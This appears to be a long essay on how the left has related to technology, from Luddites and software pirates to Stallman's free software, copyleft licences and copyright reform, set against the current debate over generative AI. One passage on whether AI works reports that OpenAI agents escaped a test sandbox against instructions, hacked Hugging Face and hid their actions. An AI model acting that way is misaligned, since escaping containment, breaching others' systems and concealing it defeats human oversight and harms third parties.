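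Mueller admits that these software pirates make awkward anti-capitalists. They banned anyone who sold pirated copies, but their release notes urged users to buy programs they enjoyed. In his words, they wanted "a differently organized capitalist space". The groups were mostly male, sometimes misogynist, and open only to people with good technical skills. Mueller compares them to a labour aristocracy, a privileged layer of skilled workers whose demands don't extend easily to everyone else. This exclusivity is an unflattering resemblance to the Luddites, who also defended a trade by keeping people out of it.

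The article's evidence supports an analogy between Luddites and hackers much better than a historical connection. Mueller doesn't identify any hackers in the 1970s or 1980s who had read about the Luddites, or any organisations that had passed on Luddite ideas to them. The pirates he describes used names like the Apple Bandit and Black Bart. Haight's magazine condemned copyright as an obstacle to "the technological evolution of information exchange", the kind of argument from progress that people normally use against Luddites.

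The stakes were also different. A knitter who lost a dispute might go hungry, while a hobbyist who couldn't copy a game had to buy it or do without. Mueller acknowledges that early piracy made no profit for an employer, so he has to stretch the idea of a labour struggle to cover unpaid work that people chose to do. Taking part in piracy also reveals little about a person's politics, since hackers hold a wide range of views, as Gabriella Coleman described in *From Internet Farming to Weapons of the Geek*.

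Scholars made the historical connection. In 2003 the law professor James Boyle called the expansion of intellectual property a "second enclosure movement". George Dafermos and Johan Söderberg later described hacking as a form of labour struggle. Mueller, who was a contributing editor at *Jacobin* by 2016, combined these ideas with Thompson's history of the English working class. At least some left-wing critics of copyright therefore saw the Luddites as predecessors well before generative AI, even if the hackers they wrote about did not.

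Mueller's theory offers one way to oppose both copy protection and generative AI on the same principle. Someone who cared about skilled people's control over their work could have objected to locked software in 1985 and to machine-made illustration in 2025. The theory is much less helpful on training data, because Haight's readers copied programs without permission partly to learn from them, and AI companies defend their own copying in similar terms.

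### Socialists who want more automation

Marx gave later socialists reasons both to fear machines and to welcome them. In his *Grundrisse* notebooks, he imagined an automatic system in which the machine has the skill instead of the worker, and society's shared knowledge becomes a productive force. Hardt and Negri drew hope from this passage. In *Capital* (1867), Marx emphasised how machinery lets employers extract more unpaid labour from each working hour. But he didn't endorse machine-breaking. He wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it, and to attack the social system instead of the machine.

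Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams were hopeful about automation in *Inventing the Future* (2015), which had the demands "full automation" and "universal basic income" on its cover. They wanted the left to speed up the replacement of human labour so that people could work less without becoming poorer. The British journalist Aaron Bastani made a similar case in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He had earlier called for a working week of 10 or 12 hours, with guaranteed housing, education and healthcare.

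These writers do not obviously support today's AI companies. In *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Williams told Kayser-Bril that left-wing automation would require the public to control the technology, presumably through the state or an international body. The video-game site Aftermath wrote that Bastani "does not appear to be on board with generative AI".

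Political parties have shown even less enthusiasm. Kayser-Bril found that Germany's Social Democrats promised in a 2024 manifesto to turn productivity gains from digital technology into shorter working hours, then dropped the promise the next year. Die Linke, which is further to the left, wanted to share the benefits of AI fairly but put this at the very end of a 60-page manifesto. Tobias Woelki, an elected official from the party, said that surveillance and algorithmic discrimination were more tangible subjects for its campaign.

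Kayser-Bril's own explanation is that generative AI cannot replace people on any meaningful scale, so it offers the left no leisure to distribute. He cites European statistics in which productivity rose until 2020 and then declined. This is weak evidence, because the decline began two years before ChatGPT, during a pandemic, and figures for whole economies are a poor measure of what a new tool can do for the firms that use it. Williams has a better explanation, which is that a party can't share out the gains from privately owned machines unless it first wins a fight over ownership or tax.

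Socialists and liberals disagree about how hard that fight would be. The economist Noah Smith writes in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that he and Merchant differ on how likely society is to build institutions that share the gains from automation. Smith doubts that men like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, will have enough power to prevent this. But he concedes that sharing the gains of the Industrial Revolution took centuries of struggle and some horrific failures.

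In the Carnegie Endowment interview, Merchant called for a "third road", in which workers have a democratic say over how employers introduce technology. When the interviewer, Jon Bateman, asked for past successes, Merchant struggled to find many. His main example was the car industry of 60 or 70 years ago, whose workers could afford houses and had good pensions. Those workers won a share of the proceeds, but the example doesn't show that they had much control over the machines.

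Some left-wing arguments for AI don't depend on who owns the models. Goedecke points out that a language model can already help a student with ADHD whom the school system serves badly, by turning a lesson into audio, a quiz or a dialogue.

### The 2026 dispute over whether the left takes AI seriously

In February 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of refusing to think about AI. His Transformer article, *The left is missing out on AI*, quoted *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which had all described chatbots as systems that predict or rearrange words without understanding them. It also quoted the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

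Kagan-Kans traced the idea to the linguist Emily Bender. In 2021, she, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers wrote the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn what language means. Kagan-Kans noted that no improvement in a model's performance could refute this. He thought journalists had mistaken a philosophical position for a finding about what models can do.

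His technical reply was that "just" predicting the next word may not be simple. To do it well across an enormous range of text, a model may have to build some representation of the things the words describe. Developers have also added other kinds of training, such as rewarding answers that people prefer and training models to work through problems step by step.

The sceptics warned that bosses would replace workers with AI and also insisted that AI couldn't do the work. These claims are compatible, although Kagan-Kans thought they contradicted each other. McCormick's moulding machines, for example, broke a union even though they made worse castings than the men they replaced.

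He argued that the scepticism arose because many researchers who expected rapid progress had left universities for companies with enough computing power. Left-wing readers, who tend to listen to academics, therefore heard mainly from the doubters who stayed. This is plausible, but his evidence for what "the left" believes is a selection of quotations, and he himself named several exceptions, including Senator Bernie Sanders and the policy writer Matt Bruenig. A historian replied in the comments that scholars in the humanities were worried mostly about education, not about whether chatbots work, because students were getting chatbots before they had learned to do the work themselves.

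Merchant soon published a reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls showing public concern, successful local campaigns against data centres, state laws and support for Hollywood's striking actors and writers in 2023. He credited left and liberal critics with much of the case against AI, including objections to training on artists' work without consent. He also suspected that people who called the left ignorant wanted to change the terms of the debate. In *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble*, the media scholar Olivier Jutel (2026) called the industry "a monstrous waste of money and resources".

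Kagan-Kans had argued that left-wing intellectuals misunderstood the technology. Merchant replied with evidence that left-wing campaigns against it were popular, but they could be popular even if Kagan-Kans was right.

Catherine Bracy sided mostly with Kagan-Kans, although her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that campaigns for AI rules in California. Bracy thinks it "doesn't really matter" politically whether AI is overhyped, since it is already changing society. She attributes much of the left's success with the public to the industry's bad behaviour. Her main criticism is that progressives talk about "surveillance capitalism" and "algorithmic bias" when people are worried about their children, their relationships and the dignity of their work. She also argues that campaigners who have dismissed the technology as unimportant cannot offer a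 convincing picture of a future with it.

Bracy proposes a broader coalition instead. At a conference in New Orleans, she helped write a declaration on "pro-human" AI with religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had died or come to harm after using chatbots. She found the others "remarkably aligned" with her. Her account is good evidence that such a coalition can agree on a text, but she doesn't test whether its message persuades more people than talk of corporate power does.

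The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The British socialist Richard Seymour called such risks "100 percent bullshit". Other critics on the left use the term "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips answered that the boy who cried wolf lived in a world with real wolves. He wanted unions and government regulation to confront the danger together.

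A month later, the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut* published a similar criticism of left-wing scepticism. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) argued that current methods were on track to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He accepted that there was a financial bubble but expected the technology to begin "a new phase of class struggle". By the autumn, then, Kagan-Kans's charge fitted the socialist press less well than it had in February.

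### "AI does not work" and "AI works for the wrong people"

Critics often treat these two claims as one, although they need different evidence. By late 2026 it was no longer reasonable to claim that AI doesn't work, if that means it can't do difficult and useful things. Jacobin describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internet against explicit instructions. The agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. The word "autocomplete" may describe part of how such a system works, but nobody could have predicted this behavior from that description.

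The sceptics' forecasts have also done badly. In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that AI's improvement, which it thought was already slowing, would stall. Transformer notes that three much more capable models came out within weeks. Merchant himself told Bateman that he wouldn't call AI useless and that it could write routine code, though people still had to check the results. The need for checking limits AI's value, because a firm that has to verify everything may not save much, but the savings will vary from job to job.

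The claim that AI works for the wrong people can stand however much the technology improves. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that its warnings about lost security and devalued crafts hold "whether or not the technology even works well". Kelly Hayes, who interviewed Merchant for the left-wing outlet Truthout, similarly introduced AI in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted* as a technology that could transform society without performing especially well.

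Merchant puts all the responsibility on companies. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026), he called the technology sophisticated but said that AI systems had hacked other companies because people had "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". This explanation is hard to reconcile with agents that ignored a direct order to stay off the web. OpenAI can still be to blame for building and running them. But if a company can't reliably control its own system, giving workers a say over the company may not be enough to control the system either.

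Whether AI works also affects what its opponents should do. Bateman suggested that if AI were mainly an excuse for layoffs and then failed, the trend would probably end fairly quickly. McCormick's machines lasted three years, but the shearing frames of Yorkshire worked, and the mills that kept them could undersell the small masters who gave them up. Opponents who expect AI to fail can wait for the bubble to burst. If it works, waiting gives their employers' competitors more time to adopt it, and a financial crash would leave the existing models in use.

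## Free software: its objection to ownership and how copyleft works

Unlike the Luddites, who could only break machines that other people owned, Richard Stallman could write replacements for the software he disliked. In 1983 he announced that he would write an entire operating system. He and his supporters explained why in essays, definitions and licences, which leave little doubt about the movement's official position. The beliefs of the thousands of programmers who used those licences are harder to establish.

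### Stallman's complaint about software owners

From 1971 Stallman worked as a programmer at the Artificial Intelligence Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In a 2018 interview for *New Left Review*, he told Rob Lucas that the staff had shared a room-sized computer with no passwords. Teenagers who connected from outside could watch the programmers work. If a teenager typed the command to shut the machine down, somebody cancelled it and asked why. Most of the programmers could have earned more elsewhere, but at the Lab they could decide how to do their work.

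Around 1980, people from the Lab founded two rival companies to sell a computer it had designed. In 1982 one of them, Symbolics, announced that MIT could no longer include the company's improvements in its own version of the software. Stallman spent the next year or more writing equivalent improvements by himself, competing with about six Symbolics programmers, so that Symbolics's weaker rival could survive. When new hardware made it impossible to continue, he started GNU as "a replacement for what they destroyed". He had lost a community of skilled workers, which helps explain why labour theorists such as Mueller like the story, although he was not defending his wages.

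In *The GNU Manifesto* (1985), Stallman argued from the golden rule that if he liked a program, he had to share it with other people who liked it, so he couldn't sign a licence that forbade sharing. He compared software licences to charging people on a space station for each litre of air. The price might be fair, but everyone would have to wear a metered mask, with cameras to catch anyone who took it off. He thought it would be better to pay for the air plant with a tax.

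His argument about copyright was narrower than many summaries suggest. He regarded copyrights and patents as permissions that society grants because it expects to benefit, and he thought copyright in books had done little harm when copying them required a printing press. He considered programs different because neighbours could easily copy them for each other, owners could withhold the source code, and people used programs instead of just reading them. Only some of these reasons apply to an illustrator's pictures.

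In answer to another objection, though, Stallman wrote that control over the use of one's ideas "really constitutes control over other people's lives". Anyone who accepted that as a general principle would find it hard to defend an artist's right to refuse AI training, though someone who accepted only the argument about programs would not.

In the manifesto, Stallman also expected programmers to earn less without ownership of software, and saw no injustice even if they earned as little as sales clerks. A trade union would have been unlikely to propose such a pay cut. He suggested funding programming through a tax on new computers, with buyers allowed to send their share to a project of their choice. He hoped that people would eventually need to spend only ten hours a week on required tasks such as "robot repair and asteroid prospecting". Bastani later proposed a similarly short working week.

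The movement did not object to selling software. The GNU Project's *Selling Free Software* says distributors may charge "a penny, a dollar, or a billion dollars" for a copy. The only limit is on the fee for source code supplied separately, since an impossibly high price would amount to hiding the code. In practice, it is hard to charge much for long, because the first customer may lawfully give copies to everyone else. Stallman also did not think that programmers had a duty to publish. In his view, they mistreat nobody by keeping a program private, but they do wrong if they pass it to someone else and keep control of it.

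### The four freedoms

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that every free program must give its users: to run it for any purpose (freedom 0), to study and change it (freedom 1), to share exact copies (freedom 2) and to share modified versions (freedom 3).

The list of freedoms starts at zero because the GNU Project added the freedom to run a program later. Around 1990 the list had three freedoms, and the project put the new one first without renumbering the others.

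Most people can't rewrite a program, so freedom 1 alone would give them little. Stallman answers that users can exercise control together. If a photo program starts sending its users' pictures to an advertiser, one programmer can remove that feature and use freedom 3 to pass the repaired version to everyone else. This control belongs to users, and the people who wrote the program get no special say.

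### How copyleft uses copyright

A programmer could achieve some of this by giving up copyright and putting a program in the public domain. The GNU Project objects in *What is Copyleft?* that a company could then change the program and sell the result without source code or permission to share it. The company's customers would not get the freedoms that the original author meant them to have.

Copyleft prevents this in several steps:

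1. The author claims copyright. By default, nobody else may now copy, change or distribute the program, apart from exceptions such as fair use.
2. The author offers everyone a licence to do these things on certain conditions.
3. Anyone who distributes a modified version must license the whole of it on the same terms and supply the source code.
4. Each recipient automatically receives a licence from the original authors, so a distributor can't add restrictions along the way.
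5. A distributor who breaks the conditions loses the licence. Further copying is then ordinary copyright infringement, and the authors can sue.

Under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991), usually called GPLv2, nobody has to accept the licence, but "nothing else grants you permission to modify or distribute the Program". A company that rejects the conditions and distributes the code anyway therefore has no defence against a claim of copyright infringement, which makes the conditions enforceable.

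Abolishing copyright would remove that threat. Users could copy any program they obtained, but its developer could still keep the source code secret, and copyleft authors could no longer require anyone to share their changes. When Sweden's Pirate Party proposed in 2009 to cut copyright to five years, Stallman, who needed copyright only as a means to an end, objected that proprietary developers could use free software's code after five years and give nothing back. He wanted the law to make them release their own source code too.

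The threat has produced software that companies would otherwise have kept for themselves. MCC, an industry consortium that normally made proprietary programs, built the GNU C++ compiler on top of an existing GNU compiler and released it as free software because the licence allowed no other way to distribute it. The GNU Project says that many employers likewise release a programmer's improvements rather than throw them away. This is the movement's own account, and it leaves out employers who avoided copyleft code from the start.

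Enforcement usually depends on copyright holders, who may lack the money or the desire to sue. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, sued the television maker Vizio as a buyer of its products rather than as a copyright holder, arguing that the licence is also a contract that entitles buyers to source code. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman set up in 1985, supported letting users enforce the licence themselves. If courts accept the contract argument, copyleft will depend somewhat less on copyright.

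### One modified program under three licences

Suppose a company improves the face recognition in a copyleft program for sorting photographs. If it uses the new version only on its own staff's computers, it has no obligations to anyone under either version of the GPL. Its obligations change once other people receive or use the program.

If a company distributes a modified version of a GPLv2 program, it must mark its changes, license the whole modified program under GPLv2 and give customers a way to get the source code. It can include the source with the program or make a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it at cost. It may charge for the program, but it can't demand a royalty when customers make more copies. The later licences keep these duties in substance.

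**It sells the program inside a locked device.** The best-known case is TiVo, a television recorder that ran a GNU/Linux system. The GNU Project's *Opposing Digital Rights Mismanagement* explains that owners could get the source code, change it and install the result, but the machine would not run afterwards. Most lawyers thought GPLv2 allowed this, although the Conservancy argues that its reference to installation scripts requires more.

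The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License* (2007), or GPLv3, closes this gap for consumer products. If our company sells a digital photo frame, it must also supply whatever a buyer needs to install a changed version of the software, including cryptographic keys. It can refuse to support that version, and it can cut the frame off from a network if the change seriously disrupts the network. The duty doesn't apply if nobody, including the company, can replace the software. It also doesn't cover most equipment made only for businesses.

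The GNU Project's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3* explains that GPLv3 allows any feature, even one that restricts copying, but buyers must be as free to remove a nasty feature as the seller was to add it. The new version also requires contributors to license any patents that users need. The movement had already boycotted Amazon over a software patent and Apple over its copyright lawsuits about the look of its programs.

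**The company runs the program on its own servers.** People upload photographs through a website and get them back sorted, but never receive a copy of the program. Neither GPLv2 nor GPLv3 requires the company to share its source code. GPLv3 explicitly excludes "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" from its definition of conveying a program.

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL, covers this case. If the company has modified the program, it must prominently offer the source code of its version to everyone who uses it over the network. According to *Do I need to provide access to source code under the AGPLv3 license?*, an article on Opensource.com, this requirement is the only material difference from GPLv3.

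| Use of the modified program | GPLv2 | GPLv3 | AGPLv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, free or paid | Same licence and source code for recipients | Same | Same |
| Sale inside a locked consumer device | Source code, but on the usual reading no keys | Source code and the means to install changes | Same as GPLv3 |
| Use on the company's servers by the public | No duty to share source code | No duty to share source code | Offer of source code to every remote user |

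Even under the AGPL, a user can obtain the code and run it on another machine, but can't change what the company's server does or make the company delete the photographs. Programmers who want copyleft to reach AI models trained on their code have a similar problem, because the existing licences cover copies of programs and works based on those programs.

### The rule against restricting use

A free licence can't exclude an army, a bank or an oil company. Freedom 0 covers "any kind of person or organization" and every kind of job, so a licence that bans commercial use is nonfree too. The Open Source Initiative approves licences by a closely related definition, which also forbids discrimination against groups of people or fields of work.

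In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman argued that software licences should not restrict what a program is used for. A government that tortures prisoners would ignore a licence that banned torture, and its courts would probably dismiss a lawsuit on grounds of national security. Copyright law may not support such conditions anyway. Authors might also ban different uses, such as processing meat, pork or spinach. An operating system contains hundreds of programs, so its users would have to check every licence before starting a job. He thought most would go back to proprietary software.

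The history of Linux supports him on commercial use. Linus Torvalds first released its kernel, the core of an operating system, in 1991 under a licence that barred people from charging for copies. He switched to the GPL the next year, which allowed companies such as Red Hat to build businesses by distributing it.

Some programmers still thought that freedom 0 protected the wrong people. In 2002 Hacktivismo, an offshoot of the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow, wrote a licence for software meant to help human rights activists. *Binary Freedom*, a history dissertation (Campbell, 2020), calls it a free software licence, but the Free Software Foundation classed it as nonfree because it restricted what people could do with the programs.

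Other authors wanted to exclude capitalists. In *The Telekommunist Manifesto* (2010), Dmytri Kleiner complained that copyleft let companies profit from shared work without sharing their own wealth. His alternative, "copyfarleft", would let worker-owned cooperatives use a work commercially, but not firms that employ wage labour. The Anti-Capitalist Software License, by Ramsey Nasser and Everest Pipkin, later allowed use by individuals, non-profits, schools and worker-owned organisations, but not by the police or the military.

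In 2018 the maintainer of Lerna, a tool for JavaScript programmers, changed its licence to bar companies that worked with the US immigration agency ICE. The project reversed the change within days after other contributors objected. A year later Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights. The Open Source Initiative said the licence did not meet its definition of open source.

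All of these licences are used far less than the GPL. Large free operating systems and foundations generally reject code with such conditions, so a programmer who adopts one of these licences loses many potential users. Douglas Crockford released software for handling JSON, a common data format, and jokingly required that people use it "for Good, not Evil". The Apache Software Foundation still banned code under that licence from its projects in 2016.

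However, Stallman probably underestimated how far a licence can deter a company. Google has long forbidden its engineers to use AGPL code, because it doesn't want to risk having to publish its own. That might satisfy an author who only wants a particular company not to use their code, but it does much less for one who wants to change what the company does, since a large firm can usually write a substitute.

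### How left-wing the movement was

Stallman is on the left, though he isn't an anti-capitalist. He told Lucas that he had supported Bernie Sanders and the Green Party. He also said that free software combined "capitalist, socialist and anarchist ideas", because businesses could sell it, the knowledge benefited everyone, and people could do what they liked with it. When Lucas suggested that free software might be anti-capitalist, Stallman replied that he opposed rule by business but favoured private companies. He welcomed right-wing supporters, and the Free Software Foundation takes no position on most other issues.

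When Lucas asked about a workers' cooperative as an alternative to Uber, Stallman started with the people using the service, whereas a socialist would normally start with the workers. He disliked Uber's low pay, but he thought it "even worse" that the company tracked passengers and made them run proprietary software. A cooperative that did the same would still be unacceptable to him, however well it paid its drivers.

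Eben Moglen, a law professor who was then the foundation's lawyer, went much further. His *dotCommunist Manifesto* of 2003 rewrote Marx and Engels's *Communist Manifesto* for the internet and listed Microsoft and Disney among the powers allied against free information. It called for an end to private property in ideas and for software to be developed as a public good. The manifesto is good evidence that a leading figure in the movement held radical views, but it was a personal statement. The GPLv3, which Moglen helped to draft a few years later, contains no such demands and lets any company use the software.

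Moglen's manifesto also called for protecting the integrity of creative works. So a person in 2003 could want to abolish property in ideas and still believe that artists deserved some protection from misuse of their work.

Marxist scholars often based their case on how programmers worked, regardless of what the programmers said they believed. Johan Söderberg argued in 2002 that opposing copyright meant opposing capitalism, and saw free software as an early example of production without owners. His *Hacking Capitalism* (2008) also examined how companies profited from volunteers' work. His account explains why free software excited socialists, but companies could also use the shared code to cut costs.

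In the early 2000s, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman did fieldwork among programmers around San Francisco and in Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system. In *The Political Agnosticism of Free and Open Source Software* (2004), she reported that developers argued passionately about free speech and good engineering but resisted attaching other causes to their work. They might happily discuss free software at an anti-globalisation conference, but would object if someone said that one of free software's aims was to oppose globalisation.

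Coleman thought this neutrality helped free software spread to groups with little else in common. Both IBM and Indymedia, a network of radical activist news sites, used it. Her fieldwork shows that the community discouraged members from promoting left-wing politics in its name. It can't show how most developers voted, since someone who avoided politics at a Debian meeting might have been a committed socialist at home.

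A public split in 1998 made the software even easier for companies to accept. Netscape, which was losing the browser market to Microsoft, had decided to publish its browser's source code after its leaders read an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond. Raymond and others saw a chance to rename the movement "open source". According to Campbell, Raymond was weary of "ideological conformity" with Stallman and wanted more companies to adopt the software. He argued that sharing code was a good way to produce it and left out the claim that users had a right to the code.

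When Raymond telephoned about the name "open source", Stallman thought about it overnight and rejected it. He later called open source an "amoral, depoliticized substitute" for his movement. The two camps still accepted nearly all the same licences and often worked on the same programs, so one usually cannot tell an author's politics from a program's licence.

Some programmers did come to free software through the left. In *in which our protagonist dreams of laurels*, a December 2025 post on wingolog, the programmer Andy Wingo recalled reading Noam Chomsky and reading about the Zapatistas in internet cafés in 1999, and seeing free software as part of the same hope for a better world. His account is useful alongside Coleman's findings, but he was looking back after 25 years, and he admits that much of his motive for programming was enjoyment.

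The free software movement firmly opposed one kind of corporate power and had many left-wing members, but it was not left-wing in the sense of seeking greater economic equality.

### Free code on other people's servers

The movement achieved much of what it set out to do. By 1992 people could combine GNU with Torvalds's kernel and run a complete free operating system. Stallman calls this the movement's main victory, because before then nobody could use a modern computer without proprietary software. Much of the internet later ran on free programs, and the Indian state of Kerala moved some of its schools to them.

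The Free Software Foundation's *There is no collective freedom without you* (2025) cites a statistic that 96 per cent of all software contains free software. This measures reuse more than freedom, because a proprietary phone app with one free component counts even if its users can't read or change the rest of the code. The foundation also says that the GPL is the fourth most used licence on one major platform for developers. Many of the more popular licences have no copyleft, so companies can put code released under them into closed products.

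Stallman counts mobile phones among the movement's main setbacks. Many run Android, which uses the Linux kernel, but they come with proprietary apps and hardware that owners often can't fully control. GPLv3 added a rule on locked devices, but it doesn't cover the kernel because Torvalds disliked the rule and kept Linux under GPLv2.

Web services weakened the strategy in another way. A person who uses an online translator sends text to a company's server and gets a translation back. Stallman considers this as bad as running a proprietary program, because the company controls the translation and sees the text. But replacing the company's code with free code would mainly give the company more freedom. He told Lucas that Twitter probably ran mostly free software already, and that this did its users no good. "I wanted to give freedom to the users, not the companies," he said.

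Copying the code doesn't solve the problem of scale either. If Facebook released all its software, anyone could set up an identical service, but their friends would still be on Facebook. Free software also has no rule against collecting personal data, and Stallman thinks this needs separate laws.

Wingo concluded that his side had won but that the victory had lost its political meaning. He dreamed about an awards ceremony for free software where Palantir, which sells data-analysis systems to armies and immigration authorities, had a booth. He now regards free software as one strategy within a wider project of human liberation, and thinks people should drop it where it doesn't serve that project. He also doubts that copyright is still a very useful tool, and fears that relying on it could put copyleft supporters on the side of "Disney and OpenAI against Google".

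One reader, Arne Babenhauserheide, replied that Wingo should imagine how powerful Palantir would be if almost all software were proprietary, since Palantir could still afford the components it needed but a small rival could not. The argument is plausible, though nobody can test it. Free code saves large companies money too, but without it a volunteer project such as Mastodon, a Twitter alternative that people can run on their own servers, might never have started.

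## Copyright reform campaigns before generative AI

Stallman had written replacements for software, but librarians, record buyers and publishers of old books couldn't do the same for the works they wanted, so they had to persuade judges and legislators or break the law. Court records, statutes and manifestos show that they disagreed about how much copyright there should be, and that many of them had no connection to the left.

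### Photocopiers, tape recorders and the 1998 extension

The medical publisher Williams & Wilkins sued the US government because librarians at the National Institutes of Health were photocopying journal articles for researchers. The publisher lost by four votes to three, and in 1975 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left the decision standing. Pamela Samuelson said in a keynote transcribed by Silicon Flatirons that the country had come within one vote of making researchers pay for every photocopy. Congress gave libraries a limited exemption in 1976 and left most other copying for teaching and research to fair use.

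Home taping divided Congress just as badly. Samuelson recalled that when a member tried to discuss a bill on it, others walked out so that too few remained for a discussion. A government study found that four in ten Americans over the age of ten taped music at home, so it would have been hard to win support for a ban. The Supreme Court's 1984 decision on taping television also protected Sony, which made the recorders, because they had substantial lawful uses. Librarians, scientists and an electronics manufacturer won these disputes without needing to object to property in ideas.

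In 1998 Congress added twenty years to existing and future copyrights. Copyright in most new works now ends seventy years after the author's death. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the extension effectively stopped works from entering the public domain between 1999 and 2019.

Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books free on the internet, challenged the Copyright Term Extension Act along with other people who reused old works. His lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, argued that the Constitution allows copyright for "limited Times" to encourage new work, and that extending the copyright on books already written can't encourage anyone to write them.

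Eric Eldred and the other challengers to the 1998 copyright extension lost *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the majority opinion, which both Antonin Scalia, a conservative, and David Souter, a liberal, joined. Support for Eldred also crossed political lines. Charles Fried, who had been Ronald Reagan's solicitor general, worked on his briefs. The free-market economist Milton Friedman and sixteen other economists filed a separate brief, estimating that the extra years would raise the expected earnings from a new work by less than 1 per cent.

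Ginsburg did write in her opinion that copyright law already protects free speech through fair use and the rule that nobody can own an idea, a point reformers could use later.

### Creative Commons

While the case was under way, Lessig and Eldred helped found Creative Commons, which published its first licences in December 2002. It used Stallman's method, a public licence with conditions, for writing, music and pictures. All six main licences require users to credit the author. An author can also forbid commercial use, and can either forbid adaptations or apply copyleft to them.

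*SOPA Blackout Was Biggest Online Protest In History, Backers Say* (New, 2012) carries a licence that lets other websites republish it without asking, provided they give credit, don't use it commercially and release any adaptations under the same terms. By contrast, a blogger wanted to reproduce some graphics from an academic study of the same protest but couldn't find any terms that allowed it (inkdroid, *Notes on Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, 2013).

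A copyright licence matters only when someone needs permission to use a work. If a judge decides that a use is fair, the user can ignore every condition in the licence, including a ban on commercial use. Creative Commons licences therefore give authors no more control over fair uses than ordinary copyright does.

The founders of Creative Commons did not want to abolish copyright. In *Free Culture* (2004), Lessig wrote that a culture in which creators couldn't get paid would be "anarchy, not freedom". Critics further to the left, such as Dmytri Kleiner, complained that the licences left control with individual producers and didn't create a real commons. Free software campaigners objected to the licences that ban sale or adaptation. Wikipedia avoided that objection in 2009 by adopting a licence that requires only credit and the same terms for adaptations.

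### File sharing and the Pirate parties

Napster, launched in 1999, let people search for songs on one another's computers and download them. The company ran a central index of the files, so judges held it responsible for infringement that it knew about and could have limited. Grokster and similar programs had no central index. Their makers cited the Sony decision to argue that they should not be liable for what users did, because the software had lawful uses. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously decided that a company is liable if it promotes a product as a way to infringe copyright, even if the product also has lawful uses. The evidence against Grokster included its efforts to attract former Napster users.

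The band Metallica sued Napster, while the rapper Chuck D defended it. Some reformers wanted to legalise non-commercial file sharing and pay copyright owners from a levy, much as Congress had tried to do with digital tape. Samuelson's keynote slides, *Generative AI* (2025), list that idea among the collective licensing proposals that failed.

The Swedish Pirate Party, founded in 2006, campaigned for copyright reform in elections. It wanted to legalise non-commercial copying, keep commercial copyright but shorten it, abolish patents and protect privacy. Its founder, Rick Falkvinge, had once belonged to the youth wing of the conservative Moderate Party, and the Pirate Party declined to place itself on the left or the right.

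In 2009 Sweden's Pirate Party won 7.1 per cent of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament, where it sat with the Greens. The German Pirates won 8.9 per cent in Berlin two years later. These parties changed few laws themselves, but they joined the street protests against ACTA, an international treaty on counterfeiting and online copying, which the European Parliament rejected in July 2012.

### Aaron Swartz and open access

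As a teenager, Aaron Swartz worked for Creative Commons on the code that lets computers recognise its licences. His *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (2008) was far more radical than anything by Lessig. Swartz objected to publishers that charged for scientific papers, and he told people with access to the papers that they had a duty to share them. He urged readers to copy information "wherever it is stored" and to oppose the "private theft of public culture", by which he meant restricting access to knowledge. Opponents of AI now use the word "theft" for copying without permission.

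Between September 2010 and January 2011, Aaron Swartz used MIT's network to download about 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. Federal prosecutors eventually charged him with thirteen felonies for wire fraud and computer crimes, but not copyright infringement. He could have been sentenced to decades in prison, although prosecutors had discussed a plea deal of about six months. He died by suicide in January 2013, before his trial.

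*As the AI Arms Race Ramps up*, an essay on Schneier on Security that contrasts Swartz's treatment with that of AI companies, states as fact that Swartz intended to publish the articles. Prosecutors also believed this and pointed to the manifesto, but he had not released the files, and the case never went to trial.

Most open access campaigners kept within the law. They asked scholars to post their papers online and, in 2012, organised a boycott of the publisher Elsevier. In February 2013 the White House told the largest research agencies to plan for free public access to the papers they funded, normally within a year of publication.

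Journals don't usually pay scholars for their articles, so scholars lost no sales income by making them free to read. Illustrators and novelists earn part of their living from sales of their work, so someone who wanted scientific papers to be free had no particular reason to want the same for novels.

### Patents on medicines

Trade unions and the left were much more united in the campaign for cheap AIDS drugs, which was about patents. A World Trade Organization agreement that took effect in 1995 required member countries to grant twenty-year patents on medicines, although poorer countries had longer to comply. In 1997 South Africa passed a law that would let it import cheaper drugs, and 39 pharmaceutical companies challenged the law in court.

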